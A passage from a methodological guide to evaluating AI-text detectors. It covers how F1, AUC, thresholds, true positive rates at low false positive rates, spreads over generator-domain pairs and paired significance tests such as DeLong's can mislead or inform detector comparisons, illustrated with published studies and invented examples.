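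On scientific abstracts, RoBERTa-Large has an F1 of 0.663 despite an AUC of 0.335, while RoBERTa-ChatGPT has a better AUC, 0.614, but an F1 of 0.046. According to the recovered rates, RoBERTa-Large flagged about 99% of both classes, and RoBERTa-ChatGPT flagged 2% of the machine abstracts and almost none of the human ones. On news and Yelp reviews, RoBERTa-Large even has the highest F1 of all 14 detectors (0.666 and 0.669), with AUCs of 0.434 and 0.465. When a detector can't separate the classes, its best Youden index is close to zero. Flagging everything and flagging nothing both give exactly zero, so the threshold that maximizes the index may fall near either extreme. F1 is near 0.67 when the detector flags almost everything and near 0 when it flags almost nothing.

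Some of these figures don't fit together. If J is the highest Youden index a detector can reach, its AUC can be at most

½ + J − J²/2

On balanced data J = 2a − 1, where a is accuracy, so DetectGPT's accuracy of 0.625 gives J = 0.25. If the threshold was the best one, the AUC can be at most 0.719, but the reported AUC is 0.742. Either the reported AUC is too high or the threshold wasn't the best one. In the second case, DetectGPT's last place on F1 is partly due to the choice of threshold.

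The results by domain can't come from the same thresholds as the overall results either. For Likelihood, which uses average log-probability, the recovered true positive rate is 76% overall and 77%, 34% and 31% in three of the four equally large domains. With the same thresholds, the rate in the fourth domain would have to be 163%, which is impossible. The study is good evidence that AUC and F1 can rank detectors very differently, but its exact F1 ranks are not very reliable.

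The study mainly aimed to apply item response theory, a method from educational testing, to detectors. The method treats each text as an exam question and each detector as a candidate, and estimates the detectors' abilities from which texts they classify correctly. Zhao and colleagues used it to select 2,088 texts that largely preserve the detectors' relative accuracy. But the estimates are based on thresholded verdicts, so they have the same problems. On the main ability dimension, DetectGPT scores 0.49 and the zero-shot detector LRR scores 1.87, although DetectGPT classifies more texts correctly (62.5% against 57.3%). LRR flags about 73% of human texts, so its higher ability score may partly reflect a tendency to flag text as AI-generated.

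Stowe and Patil found similar disagreements among 15 versions of six public detectors. They ranked the versions on each of seven test sets from four benchmarks and averaged the ranks, so the best possible average is 1 and the worst is 15.

| Detector | F1, threshold 0.5 | F1, equal error rate | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive, trained on MAGE | 3.86 | 4.43 | 10.00 | 10.43 |
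| Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon-7B | 6.29 | 7.00 | 2.14 | 2.71 |
| DeTeCtive, trained on TuringBench | 8.43 | 9.43 | 14.00 | 13.57 |
| Zippy (LZMA) | 11.57 | 8.14 | 7.71 | 8.29 |
| BiScope, trained on essays | 14.57 | 14.43 | 7.43 | 6.71 |

The version of DeTeCtive trained on MAGE has the best F1 rank at a threshold of 0.5 but one of the worst AUC ranks. It classifies a text by finding the most similar texts in a labelled collection, which may produce only a few distinct scores and lower its AUC. The gap is smaller than it looks from the ranks, since its mean AUC is 0.79 and Fast-DetectGPT's is 0.80.

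The TuringBench version shows more clearly how F1 can mislead. Its mean AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing, and on three extra collections of only human writing it flagged an average of 97% of the texts as AI-generated. Yet its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is higher than those of Zippy and the essay version of BiScope, whose mean AUCs are 0.71 and 0.76.

The human collections also show that few of these detectors combine a low false positive rate with good recall. The collections contain 1,630 short stories, 5,000 school essays and 5,000 sets of posts by Twitter users. No detector classified more than 80% of these texts correctly on average while also catching more than 80% of the machine texts in the benchmarks. Binoculars classified 96% of the human texts correctly and caught 50% of the machine texts. The MAGE version of DeTeCtive classified 59% of the human texts correctly and caught 83%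 of the machine texts.

Changing the threshold rule moved Binoculars' mean rank from 11.00 to 1.00 on recall and from 2.57 to 11.71 on precision. These changes are suspiciously large. At the equal error rate, a detector's recall should match the share of human texts it classifies correctly, so a detector with a mean AUC rank of 4.00 should not rank first on recall in all seven sets and also near the bottom on average recall. Stowe and Patil may have set or applied the equal-error-rate threshold incorrectly.

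### Carrying a threshold to new domains

A threshold that works on one kind of writing can fail badly on another. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* tests this with classifiers trained on HC3 Plus, which adds translated, summarised and paraphrased texts to HC3. The researchers chose the threshold for each classifier that gave the highest balanced accuracy on HC3 Plus validation texts. They used the resulting thresholds, 0.72 for BERT and 0.76 for RoBERTa, in every test.

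On new question-and-answer texts from HC3 Plus, balanced accuracy was 98.3% for BERT and 99.5% for RoBERTa. On the English part of M4 the results looked like this:

| Domain | BERT, TPR | BERT, FPR | RoBERTa, TPR | RoBERTa, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 84.7% | 9.9% | 89.3% | 51.6% |
| WikiHow | 68.1% | 6.6% | 79.3% | 49.2% |
| Reddit | 72.4% | 0.9% | 93.8% | 46.1% |
| arXiv abstracts | 80.2% | 41.5% | 84.6% | 0.0% |
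| Peer reviews | 49.8% | 0.0% | 79.3% | 0.7% |

RoBERTa flags half of the human Wikipedia articles and none of the human abstracts, while BERT does worst on the abstracts. Averaged over the five domains, their balanced accuracies are 79.6% and 77.9%, which gives no hint of this. (RoBERTa's lack of false positives on the abstracts may owe something to the formatting of M4's human abstracts, described earlier.)

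The difference between a bad threshold and a bad ranking is clearer in the collection of 1.39 million texts. RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.807 there but classified only 52.7% of the texts correctly, while labeling every text as human would have been correct for 74% of them.

The best classifier in the study combines DeBERTa with 30 measured features, such as readability. With its threshold fixed at 0.60, it caught 90.6% of M4's machine texts and flagged 18.6% of the human ones. Over five training runs with different random seeds, its balanced accuracy on M4 had a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points, which the study calls highly stable, but its false positive rate had a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Balanced accuracy varied less because changes in the two error rates partly cancel, but a user who cares about false accusations would notice the difference between runs.

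A new generator does not change the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, but it can lower the true positive rate. The same classifier caught 99.6% of answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82.7% of those by Gemini 3.0 Pro.

With several domains, an evaluator can set one global threshold or one for each domain. Suppose a global threshold for the hypothetical detector A flags 75 of 1,500 human texts (5%), with 500 texts each from news, essays and reviews. If A gives reviews higher scores than news, those 75 might be 2 news articles, 10 essays and 63 reviews. The false positive rate would be 0.4% for news and 12.6% for reviews. With separate thresholds, the rate would be 5% in each domain, and A would catch more machine-written news and fewer machine-written reviews.

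Separate thresholds for each domain are better when the user knows which kind of text is coming in and has human examples of each kind. They require more human texts, because each domain needs enough to set its own threshold. They can't be set for an unseen domain, so a test on held-out domains should use the global threshold. Both detectors in a comparison must use the same kind of threshold, because giving detector A separate thresholds and detector B a global one would favour A for reasons unrelated to its scores.

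### Detection at a 1% false positive rate

The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate measures how much machine text a detector catches when its user tolerates few false accusations. An evaluator can measure it like this:

1. Set aside human texts that are in neither the training set nor the test set.
2. Score them and sort the scores. With 1,000 texts, use the eleventh-highest score as the threshold, so that at most ten lie above it.
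3. Apply the threshold to the test set. Report the share of machine texts flagged in each cell and the share of human test texts flagged in each domain.

Many studies don't use separate human texts to set the threshold. Stowe and Patil, for example, define the measure as the highest true positive rate achievable on the test data with a false positive rate under the limit. This is a point on the ROC curve and fairly describes how the detector ranks texts, but it assumes that the user can find the right threshold in advance.

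Tufts and colleagues argue that the standard measure should be the share of machine texts a detector catches at a low false positive rate. In one of their tasks, a detector with an AUC of 0.89 caught less than 20% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate.

The weakness of the measure is that it depends on very few texts. For a false positive rate f estimated from n human texts, the Wilson interval is a good approximate 95% interval:

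[f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1−f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 human texts, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so a threshold set for 1% may allow almost twice that. Tufts and colleagues had 500 human texts per task, so 1% was five texts, and the interval runs from 0.4% to 2.3%.

A small error in the false positive rate can change the true positive rate a lot, because ROC curves are often steep at the left edge. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, Originality.ai caught 77% of Claude Opus 4's texts when the false positive rate was limited to 0.5%, and 86% when the limit was 1%. The standard error for a proportion covers only the sampling of machine texts. A bootstrap can also cover the error from setting the threshold on a sample of human texts, if each round resamples those texts, resets the threshold and then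 resamples the test texts.

Testing a stricter limit on the false positive rate takes far more human texts. Stowe and Patil also rank detectors at a 0.01% false positive rate, but most of their test sets have about 5,000 human texts, so a single false positive puts a detector at about 0.02%, over the limit. Even with no false positives in n texts, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. Showing that a detector stays below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 human texts with no false positives.

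### Policy caps

Jabarian and Imas turn the same idea into a rule for choosing a detector. The user first picks a policy cap, the highest acceptable false positive rate. The evaluator then sets each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares how many machine texts the detectors miss. The cap means the same thing for every detector. These are the shares of Claude Opus 4's texts that each detector missed:

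| Detector | Cap 0.01% | Cap 0.5% | Cap 1% | Cap 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 51.3% | 23.0% | 13.7% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Claude Opus 4 was the hardest of the four generators for Originality.ai to detect. With the false positive rate capped at 0.5%, Originality.ai missed only 0.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's texts, and Pangram missed at most 0.4% of any generator's texts.

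GPTZero misses every AI-generated text when the false positive rate is capped at 0.5%, but only 2.9% of them at the next higher cap. Its scores cluster at the extremes, and the same 0.71% of human texts, about 14 of 1,992, are flagged at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A 0.5% cap allows only nine false positives, so the threshold has to rise until GPTZero flags nothing. The 95% interval for 14 in 1,992 runs from 0.4% to 1.2%, so with a different sample of human texts GPTZero might have met the 0.5% cap and still detected AI-generated texts.

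The sample of 1,992 texts is too small to test the strictest cap, since 0.01% of it is 0.2 of a text. Pangram's actual false positive rate at that cap was 0.05%, or one text, which is five times the limit. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same human texts they used to check the caps, so detectors would probably exceed some of the other caps on a new sample. Pangram's lead is large enough at every cap up to 1% that these problems don't put it in doubt.

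### Which measure to report

AUC is the best general measure for a table of pairs. It doesn't change when one study has more machine texts than another, and it doesn't penalise a detector for a badly chosen default threshold. Stowe and Patil also find it valuable in most situations, because it covers every threshold a user might choose. But it can't show that a usable threshold exists, or that one threshold works in every domain.

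A user who acts on individual verdicts also needs to know the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. If 5% of submissions are machine-written and a detector catches 80% of them, cutting its false positive rate from 5% to 1% raises the share of flags that are correct from 46% to 81%. Two detectors with almost the same AUC can have very different true positive rates at such low false positive rates. On G1's news, A and B have AUCs of 0.970 and 0.966, but if A gives a few human articles very high scores, B could easily catch more machine text at a 1% false positive rate.

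F1 is harder to justify as a main result. It suits cases such as spam filtering, where machine text is common, a false positive does little harm, and machine text is about as common in the test set as in real use. Comparisons with older studies may also require it. An F1 score should be reported with its threshold, the rule used to choose that threshold, the positive class, and the F1 from flagging every text. Publishing the true and false positive rates for each cell is even more useful, because readers can calculate F1 from them at any prevalence.

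## Means, standard deviations and worst cases over pairs

A dozen results for each detector are hard to compare at a glance, so most studies reduce them to a mean and a standard deviation. The table below repeats the AUCs of the invented detectors, with A's first in each cell, and adds the averages for each generator and domain.

| Generator | News | Essays | Reviews | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
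| G1 | 0.970 / 0.966 | 0.955 / 0.946 | 0.930 / 0.924 | 0.952 / 0.945 |
| G2 | 0.962 / 0.950 | 0.948 / 0.933 | 0.915 / 0.907 | 0.942 / 0.930 |
| G3 | 0.925 / 0.930 | 0.910 / 0.920 | 0.872 / 0.869 | 0.902 / 0.906 |
| G4 | 0.880 / 0.820 | 0.862 / 0.787 | 0.825 / 0.735 | 0.856 / 0.781 |
| Mean | 0.934 / 0.917 | 0.919 / 0.897 | 0.886 / 0.859 | 0.913 / 0.891 |

In the bottom row, A leads by 0.02 to 0.03 on every kind of writing, but the right-hand column shows that its lead depends on the generator. A leads by 0.075 on G4 and by about 0.01 on G1 and G2, and trails slightly on G3. A study with room for only a few averages should therefore report both sets.

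For n results x₁, …, xₙ with mean x̄, the standard deviation is

SD = √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Some studies divide by n instead, which would lower A's standard deviation from 0.045 to 0.043.

| | Mean | SD over pairs | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.913 | 0.045 | 0.920 | 0.825 |
| B | 0.891 | 0.073 | 0.922 | 0.735 |
| A minus B | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.0085 | −0.010 |

### Overlapping standard deviations

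In a paper, these results would appear as 0.913 ± 0.045 and 0.891 ± 0.073. A's range, 0.868 to 0.958, lies inside B's, but this does not show that the detectors are equally good. The standard deviations mostly reflect how much harder some pairs are than others, and the same pairs are hard for both detectors. If a detector C had an AUC exactly 0.010 below A's in every cell, it would have a mean of 0.903 and the same standard deviation as A. Their ranges would overlap almost completely, even though A is better on every pair.

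The differences within each cell remove the difficulty that the detectors share. If r is the correlation between the two detectors' AUCs over the pairs, then

SD²(A − B) = SD²(A) + SD²(B) − 2r × SD(A) × SD(B)

Here r is 0.95, which gives 0.033. With no correlation it would be 0.086.

The standard deviation of the differences is still larger than their mean of 0.022. The size of A's lead therefore depends heavily on the pair, but this doesn't make the lead a matter of chance. Without G4, the mean difference is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.008.

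### What a plus-minus sign can mean

Papers print several quite different spreads in the same way, and many don't explain which one they mean.

| Spread | What changes | What more data does |
|---|---|---|
| Over pairs | The generator and domain | More pairs estimate it better but don't shrink it |
| Over training runs | The random seed | Averaging more runs makes the mean steadier |
| Sampling error in a cell | Which texts happen to be in the test | More texts shrink it |

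Earlier sections reported different kinds of spread: El Attar and colleagues' 0.138 was over pairs, the DeBERTa classifier's 4.6 points were over training runs, and Tang and colleagues' intervals covered sampling error. A detector can have a small spread of one kind and a large one of another. For example, its scores on biomedical text may be poor but nearly identical across five training runs.

*C-HAT-Bench* uses the ± sign for another kind of spread, the variation in score from one document to the next. One of its tasks is to find where a text switches between human and machine writing, and one method has a boundary F1 of 0.380 ± 0.232 when the machine passages are short and scattered. The 0.232 is the standard deviation over 1,886 documents. If the documents were independent, the standard error of the mean would be 0.232/√1,886, or about 0.005. Many of them derive from the same source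 texts, so the standard error is probably somewhat higher, but still far below 0.232.

For A's twelve cells, the same division (0.045/√12 = 0.013) understates the uncertainty of the mean if the values in cells that share a generator tend to rise and fall together.

### Removing sampling error from the spread

Even if a detector were equally good on every pair, its measured results would differ because each cell has its own sample of texts. The observed variance (the square of the standard deviation) therefore has two parts. When the errors in different cells are independent,

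observed variance ≈ variance of the true AUCs + average sampling variance

For the invented detector A, the calculation goes like this:

1. Square the observed standard deviation: 0.045² is about 0.00202.
2. Calculate the standard error of each of the twelve AUCs with Hanley and McNeil's formula or a bootstrap. By the formula, they run from 0.0055 on G1's news to 0.0132 on G4's reviews.
3. Square the standard errors and average them, which gives 0.00009.
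4. Subtract: 0.00202 − 0.00009 = 0.00193.
5. Take the square root, which is 0.044.

The correction lowers B's standard deviation from 0.073 to 0.072. It hardly matters with cells as large as 500 texts per class. With 50 per class, the average sampling variance would be about ten times as large, and A's observed standard deviation would be around 0.053 even though its true AUCs varied no more. Small cells can therefore make a detector look less consistent than it is. If the subtraction gives a negative number, researchers usually report zero, which means that sampling error alone could account for the spread.

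The invented cells aren't fully independent, because the four cells in a domain share their human texts. An error that moves all four together adds less to the spread than four separate errors would, so subtracting the whole sampling variance overcorrects slightly. The exact correction is the average sampling variance minus the average covariance between the errors of different cells. The corrected figure also still includes variation from luck in training. Each of A's classifiers fills a whole row, so an unlucky run would lower three cells at once.

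### Fifteen models as writers and detectors

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger table, for which 15 general-purpose language models wrote texts and then judged one another's. Two of the models date from 2023 or early 2024, five from 2024 or 2025, and eight from 2026.

Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 human texts on many topics from the benchmark M4GT-Bench, together with 1,000 matching prompts. Each of the 15 models wrote one text per prompt, usually of 150 to 300 words. Each model then labeled all 15,000 machine texts and the 1,000 human texts as human or machine, and explained each label. Of the 240,000 verdicts requested, 233,428 were usable. The researchers left out the rest instead of counting them as errors.

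The results form 225 cells, one for each combination of generator and detector. Each cell's F1 is calculated on 1,000 texts from one generator and 1,000 human texts that are the same in every cell, with machine text as the positive class. The mean F1 is 69.5%, barely above the 66.7% a detector would get by flagging every text as machine-generated, and the standard deviation is 31.7 percentage points.

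About 97% of the variance behind that large standard deviation lies between the detectors, whose mean F1 runs from 2.5% for Qwen2.5-72B to 99.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a typical detector, the standard deviation over the 15 generators is only about 6 points, so the large figure is not a sign that detection depends heavily on the generator. The models from 2026 average 93.1% as detectors, compared with 52.5% for the middle group and 22.8% for the oldest. The two oldest models missed more than 80% of machine texts, and the middle group wrongly flagged 36.5% of human texts.

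| Detector | Mean F1 | SD over generators | Lowest F1 | Generator with the lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2 | 1.5 | 93.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.9 | 0.2 | 98.3 | GLM-5.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.9 | 0.5 | 97.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.4 | 1.2 | 92.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75.5 | 4.3 | 66.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |

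Gemini is slightly better than GPT-5.5 on average, but its standard deviation is 1.5 against GPT-5.5's 0.2, mostly because of its score on its own texts. It beats GPT-5.5 on 14 of the 15 generators, by 0.1 to 0.9 points, and loses by 4.8 points on its own. Without that cell, its standard deviation would be 0.4. A small standard deviation doesn't by itself make a detector good. Qwen2.5-72B's is 3.8, lower than GPT-4o's, because it misses nearly every machine text, whichever model wrote it.

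A generator's average score depends on which detectors are included. Over all 15 detectors, Claude Opus 4.7's texts are the hardest to detect, with a mean F1 of 64.1%, and Llama 3.3's are the easiest, with 74.0%. But for the five detectors that average above 95%, Gemini's texts are the hardest, at 96.0%, while Claude's are at 98.1%. The average over all 15 includes detectors that label almost everything human, so it is little help in choosing among good detectors.

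### How shared human texts narrow the spread

A detector has the same false positives in all 15 of its cells, because every cell uses the same human texts. On most generators, Claude Opus 4.7 has an F1 of about 97.0% and an accuracy of 96.9%. For balanced data, those scores imply a true positive rate of about 100% and a false positive rate of about 6%. At that false positive rate, F1 can't rise much above 97% even if the detector catches every machine text, and 11 of Claude's 15 scores lie between 96.7% and 97.0%.

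With another sample of 1,000 human texts, the false positive rate might have been anywhere from about 5% to 8%. All 15 scores would then have moved up or down together by as much as 0.7 points, and the standard deviation over generators would have stayed nearly the same. The standard deviation therefore doesn't reflect this uncertainty, which affects Claude's mean in full. If each generator had been tested with a separate set of human texts, the error would have differed from score to score and increased the standard deviation. This matters most for detectors whose scores barely vary, such as GPT-5.5, whose standard deviation of 0.2 would probably have been closer to 0.3.

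Every cell mixes all the topics, so the average hides differences between domains. The 0.2 therefore also doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is equally reliable on news and on essays.

### Equal weights, text counts and model families

A mean weighted by the number of texts in each pair measures how well the detector does on a text drawn at random from the benchmark. That is rarely of interest, because those counts usually depend on what was convenient to collect.

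The choice of weights can change the ranking. *C-HAT-Bench* produces machine text in four ways: continuing a human opening, filling gaps, rewriting, and writing from a prompt. Prompted texts make up 48% of the dataset and continuations 12%, but the benchmark's averages by domain weight the four types of text equally. With equal weights, BLOOMZ-3B, a multilingual classifier, has a mean AUC of 0.812 and ReMoDetect, a classifier built on a reward model, has 0.793. Weighting by the number of texts would put ReMoDetect ahead, with 0.803 against 0.797.

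Weighting every cell equally can still give more weight to developers who release many models. If G1 and G2 in the invented table were two versions of one model, weighting each family equally would raise A's mean lead from 0.022 to 0.027. If G3 and G4 were the related ones instead, the lead would fall to 0.018. In Yuan and colleagues' table, three of the 15 generators come from OpenAI and one from Google. As a detector, Gemini leads GPT-5.5 by 0.3 points when each generator has equal weight, but by less than 0.1 when each developer does. On the eight generators from 2026 alone, GPT-5.5 leads by 0.2 points. That last average is the most useful of the three for someone who mainly expects text from current models.

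The weights matter even more in another analysis by Yuan and colleagues, which tested whether models recognise their own writing better than that of other models. For each detector, they subtracted its mean accuracy on other models' texts from its accuracy on its own. They calculated significance with a bootstrap that resampled prompts, and used Holm's method to correct for running 15 tests. The main comparison used only other models of the same generation. Two further versions used all 14 other models, one weighting each model equally and the other weighting each generation equally. The table gives the differences in percentage points for the nine detectors with a significant result in any version, with asterisks marking the significant differences.

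| Detector | Same generation | All models equal | All generations equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +2.96* | +7.12* | +5.42* |
| Qwen3.6 Max | +1.86* | +0.89* | +0.58* |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | +5.90* | +0.93 | −0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.86* | +0.29 | +0.11 |
| GPT-4o | −0.99 | +1.73* | +0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.05 | −5.16* | −6.72* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −8.15* | −3.55* | −5.29* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.06* | −5.34* | −5.43* |
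| GLM-5.1 | −5.76* | −7.14* | −7.24* |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems bad at recognising its own texts only when the comparison includes older models, whose texts it detects more easily, so the same-generation comparison is fairer. Five detectors each show a significant difference that keeps the same direction in all three versions of the comparison; two do better on their own texts and three do worse. Both sides use the same human texts, so false positives cancel out, and Gemini's five-point gap in accuracy means it catches about ten percentage points fewer of its own texts than of other models' texts.

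These results show no general advantage. Ji and colleagues, whose team shared several members with Yuan's, reported one for six models in 2025. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier finding was accidental or contained errors, but the choice of models could also explain it, since the effect varies so much between models.

A printed mean sometimes omits some of the results in its row. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested detectors on texts that six generators had rewritten or polished, but the means in the tables for rewritten and polished texts average only four generators, leaving out ChatGPT and GPT-4o. For rewritten news, Fast-DetectGPT ranks third of eight detectors by the printed mean (0.509) but sixth by the mean over all six generators (0.450). Recalculating a mean from the published results is quick and worth doing before relying on a ranking.

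Ebrahimi and colleagues also report a case where no weighting helps much. On ChatGPT's news texts, Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was 0.268 when ChatGPT had rewritten a human text, 0.731 when it had polished one, 0.780 when it had expanded one and 0.991 when it had written freely. The mean of 0.692 describes none of these uses. They conclude that AUCs are meaningful only when reported separately for each task. This is slightly too strong, because a mean can still help to rank detectors, but the mean shouldn't appear without the separate results.

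### Worst pairs and quantiles

A user who can't predict what texts will arrive may care more about the worst pair than about the mean. Both invented detectors do worst on G4's reviews, where A leads by 0.090, four times its lead in the means.

The lowest result comes from a single pair, and it tends to fall as a study adds pairs, even if the detector is no worse on the new ones. Suppose a detector's true AUC is 0.90 on all twelve pairs. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured AUC will be about 0.88 on average with 500 texts per class, and about 0.85 with 50. A reported worst case should therefore name the pair and include an interval, and it is comparable only between detectors tested on the same pairs.

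A low quantile depends less on a single cell than the worst case does. The 10% quantile, below which a tenth of the results fall, is 0.863 for A and 0.790 for B. With twelve cells, it is close to the second-lowest result, so quantiles are more useful for larger tables.

B's median AUC is slightly higher than A's (0.922 against 0.920), even though A leads on ten of the twelve pairs and the median of the differences is 0.0085 in A's favour. This can happen because the two medians come from different pairs. A comparison of detectors should therefore take the difference on each pair before summarising, although the order doesn't matter for means.

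One pair can also account for nearly all of the difference between two detectors' means. Across the nine pairs from Ebrahimi and colleagues tabulated near the start, Fast-DetectGPT has a mean AUC of 0.911 and RADAR has 0.868. Leaving out RADAR's worst pair, biomedical text by Claude 3, reduces Fast-DetectGPT's lead from 0.043 to less than 0.001. The original table gives a mean for each generator but no standard deviation, so readers have to check the individual pairs to notice this.

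*C-HAT-Bench* summarises its results by domain with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, which here measures how much the detectors in a group differ from one another within a domain. The range averages 0.18 for zero-shot detectors and 0.31 for trained ones, and *C-HAT-Bench* takes this as evidence that the two groups respond differently to domains. But individual detectors vary across the five domains by similar amounts in both groups. The standard deviation of a detector's AUC, calculated from the published averages, has a mean of 0.085 for zero-shot detectors and 0.092 for trained ones. The larger range for trained detectors therefore seems to come mostly from mixing good detectors with some that are close to chance.

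The individual domain results are more useful to someone with a particular kind of text. SpecDetect, a zero-shot detector that analyses fluctuations in token probabilities, has the highest mean AUC over the five domains, 0.833, but scores only 0.675 on literature. Binoculars averages 0.742 but scores 0.809 on literature, so it is the better choice for a fiction magazine.

### Mean ranks and small differences near 1

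Some studies rank the detectors in each cell and average the ranks, as Stowe and Patil did over their test sets. This stops one extreme cell from dominating the average, but it also discards the size of every difference. In the 15-by-15 table, Gemini has a mean rank of 1.3 among the 15 detectors and GPT-5.5 has 3.1, which makes a 0.3-point difference in mean F1 look large. Gemini's 4.8-point loss on its own texts lowers its rank by only four places in one cell. Ranks also depend on which other detectors are included, so adding a few similar detectors can widen the rank gap between two others whose scores haven't changed.

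Because AUC can't exceed 1, both standard deviations and the differences between detectors tend to shrink on easy pairs. Raising AUC from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the share of comparisons that a detector gets wrong, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.71 reduces that share by a thirtieth, but these gains raise the mean over pairs by the same amount.

Log-odds, log(AUC/(1 − AUC)), stretch the scale near 1. In log-odds, A's smallest lead on G4 is 0.48 and its largest lead on any other generator is 0.29. The first is 1.7 times the second, compared with four times on the AUC scale. A's largest leads are still on G4, but its lead on G2's news no longer looks negligible. A gets 3.8% of comparisons wrong there, while B gets 5.0% wrong.

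Log-odds are infinite for an AUC of exactly 1, and close to 1 they magnify sampling error along with real differences. They also give a lot of weight to improvements on pairs where both detectors may already be good enough. Plain AUC is therefore better for the main table, and log-odds are useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on the scale.

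## Testing a difference between two detectors on one pair

In the invented comparison, detector A has an AUC of 0.962 on G2's news and detector B has 0.950. A different sample of 500 human and 500 machine articles would have given slightly different AUCs, and A's lead of 0.012 might have doubled or disappeared. A significance test helps judge whether a lead of this size could come from the choice of test texts alone.

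### P-values and intervals

The null hypothesis is that both detectors have the same AUC on all texts of this kind, not just the ones collected. The p-value is the probability of measuring a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. Most researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05. At that threshold, about one in twenty comparisons between detectors with the same AUC will be significant by chance.

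A p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean there is a 3% chance that the detectors are equally good. A small test can easily miss a real difference, so a p-value of 0.4 doesn't show that they are equally good.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true difference. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new texts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. When the interval excludes zero, the p-value is normally below 0.05. The interval is more useful than the p-value because it also shows how large the difference might be.

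### Why the test should be paired

Suppose the 500 human articles happen to include several that read like machine text. Both detectors' AUCs will then fall, but the difference between them may hardly change. A paired test takes this into account:

SE²(A − B) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)

Here r is the correlation between the two AUC estimates, which measures how closely they would rise and fall together from one sample of texts to the next. (The correlation of 0.95 in the previous section was over generator-domain pairs, which is a different thing.)

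Suppose two detectors have AUCs of 0.90 and 0.88 on the same 500 texts per class, and r is 0.6.

1. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the standard errors of the two AUCs are 0.0101 and 0.0110.
2. The formula above gives a standard error of 0.0095 for the difference.
3. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z = 0.020/0.0095, or about 2.1.
4. In a normal distribution, values at least this far from zero have a probability of about 0.035, which is the p-value.
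5. The 95% interval is 0.020 ± 1.96 × 0.0095, or 0.001 to 0.039.

Treating the two AUCs as independent would give a standard error of 0.0149 and a p-value of 0.18. A comparison on separate texts would need about 1,240 texts per class for each detector to be as precise as the paired test.

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0149 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.0125 | 0.11 |
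| 0.6 | 0.0095 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 0.0048 | below 0.001 |

The intervals for the separate AUCs are 0.880 to 0.920 and 0.858 to 0.902. They overlap even though the paired difference is significant.

A reader who has only the published AUCs usually doesn't know r. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language model tests, recommends publishing the correlation between the two models' scores along with the paired difference and its standard error. If the correlation isn't published, readers can still treat the AUCs as independent, which is a cautious choice if the same texts tend to be hard for both detectors.

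For example, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 306 scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and light rewrites of them by Gemini 3 Flash. Pangram's AUC was 0.98 and GPTZero's was 0.92. Even if the two AUCs are treated as independent, z is about 4.6, so Pangram's lead on these texts is very unlikely to be chance.

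The correlation can change a lot with the kind of text. On abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and their rewrites, the rank correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores was 0.74. It was 0.19 after the same texts had been processed by a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. These are correlations between scores, not between AUC estimates, and the first is high partly because both detectors separated human from machine text. Evaluators should therefore estimate r from their own test instead of taking it from another study.

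### DeLong's test

The standard way to do this comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. Their test makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. It needs each detector's score for every text:

1. For each machine text, find the share of human texts that score lower, counting ties as half. This is the machine text's contribution to the AUC.
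2. For each human text, find the share of machine texts that score higher, again counting ties as half. The average contribution is the AUC in both classes.
3. Do the same for the other detector.
4. Over the m machine texts, calculate the covariance between A's contributions and B's, and call it C₁. Over the n human texts, calculate the same covariance and call it C₂. Then

Cov(AUC_A, AUC_B) = C₁/m + C₂/n

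5. Find the variance of each AUC in the same way, using the variance of one detector's contributions in place of the covariance.
6. Calculate

z = (AUC_A − AUC_B) / √[ Var(AUC_A) + Var(AUC_B) − 2 Cov(AUC_A, AUC_B) ]

and look up the p-value in a normal distribution.

The ten texts from the AUC example are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a second detector gives the five human texts, in the same order as before, scores of 0.15, 0.30, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.75, and the five machine texts scores of 0.20, 0.45, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95. These are the contributions:

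| Text | First detector | Second detector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
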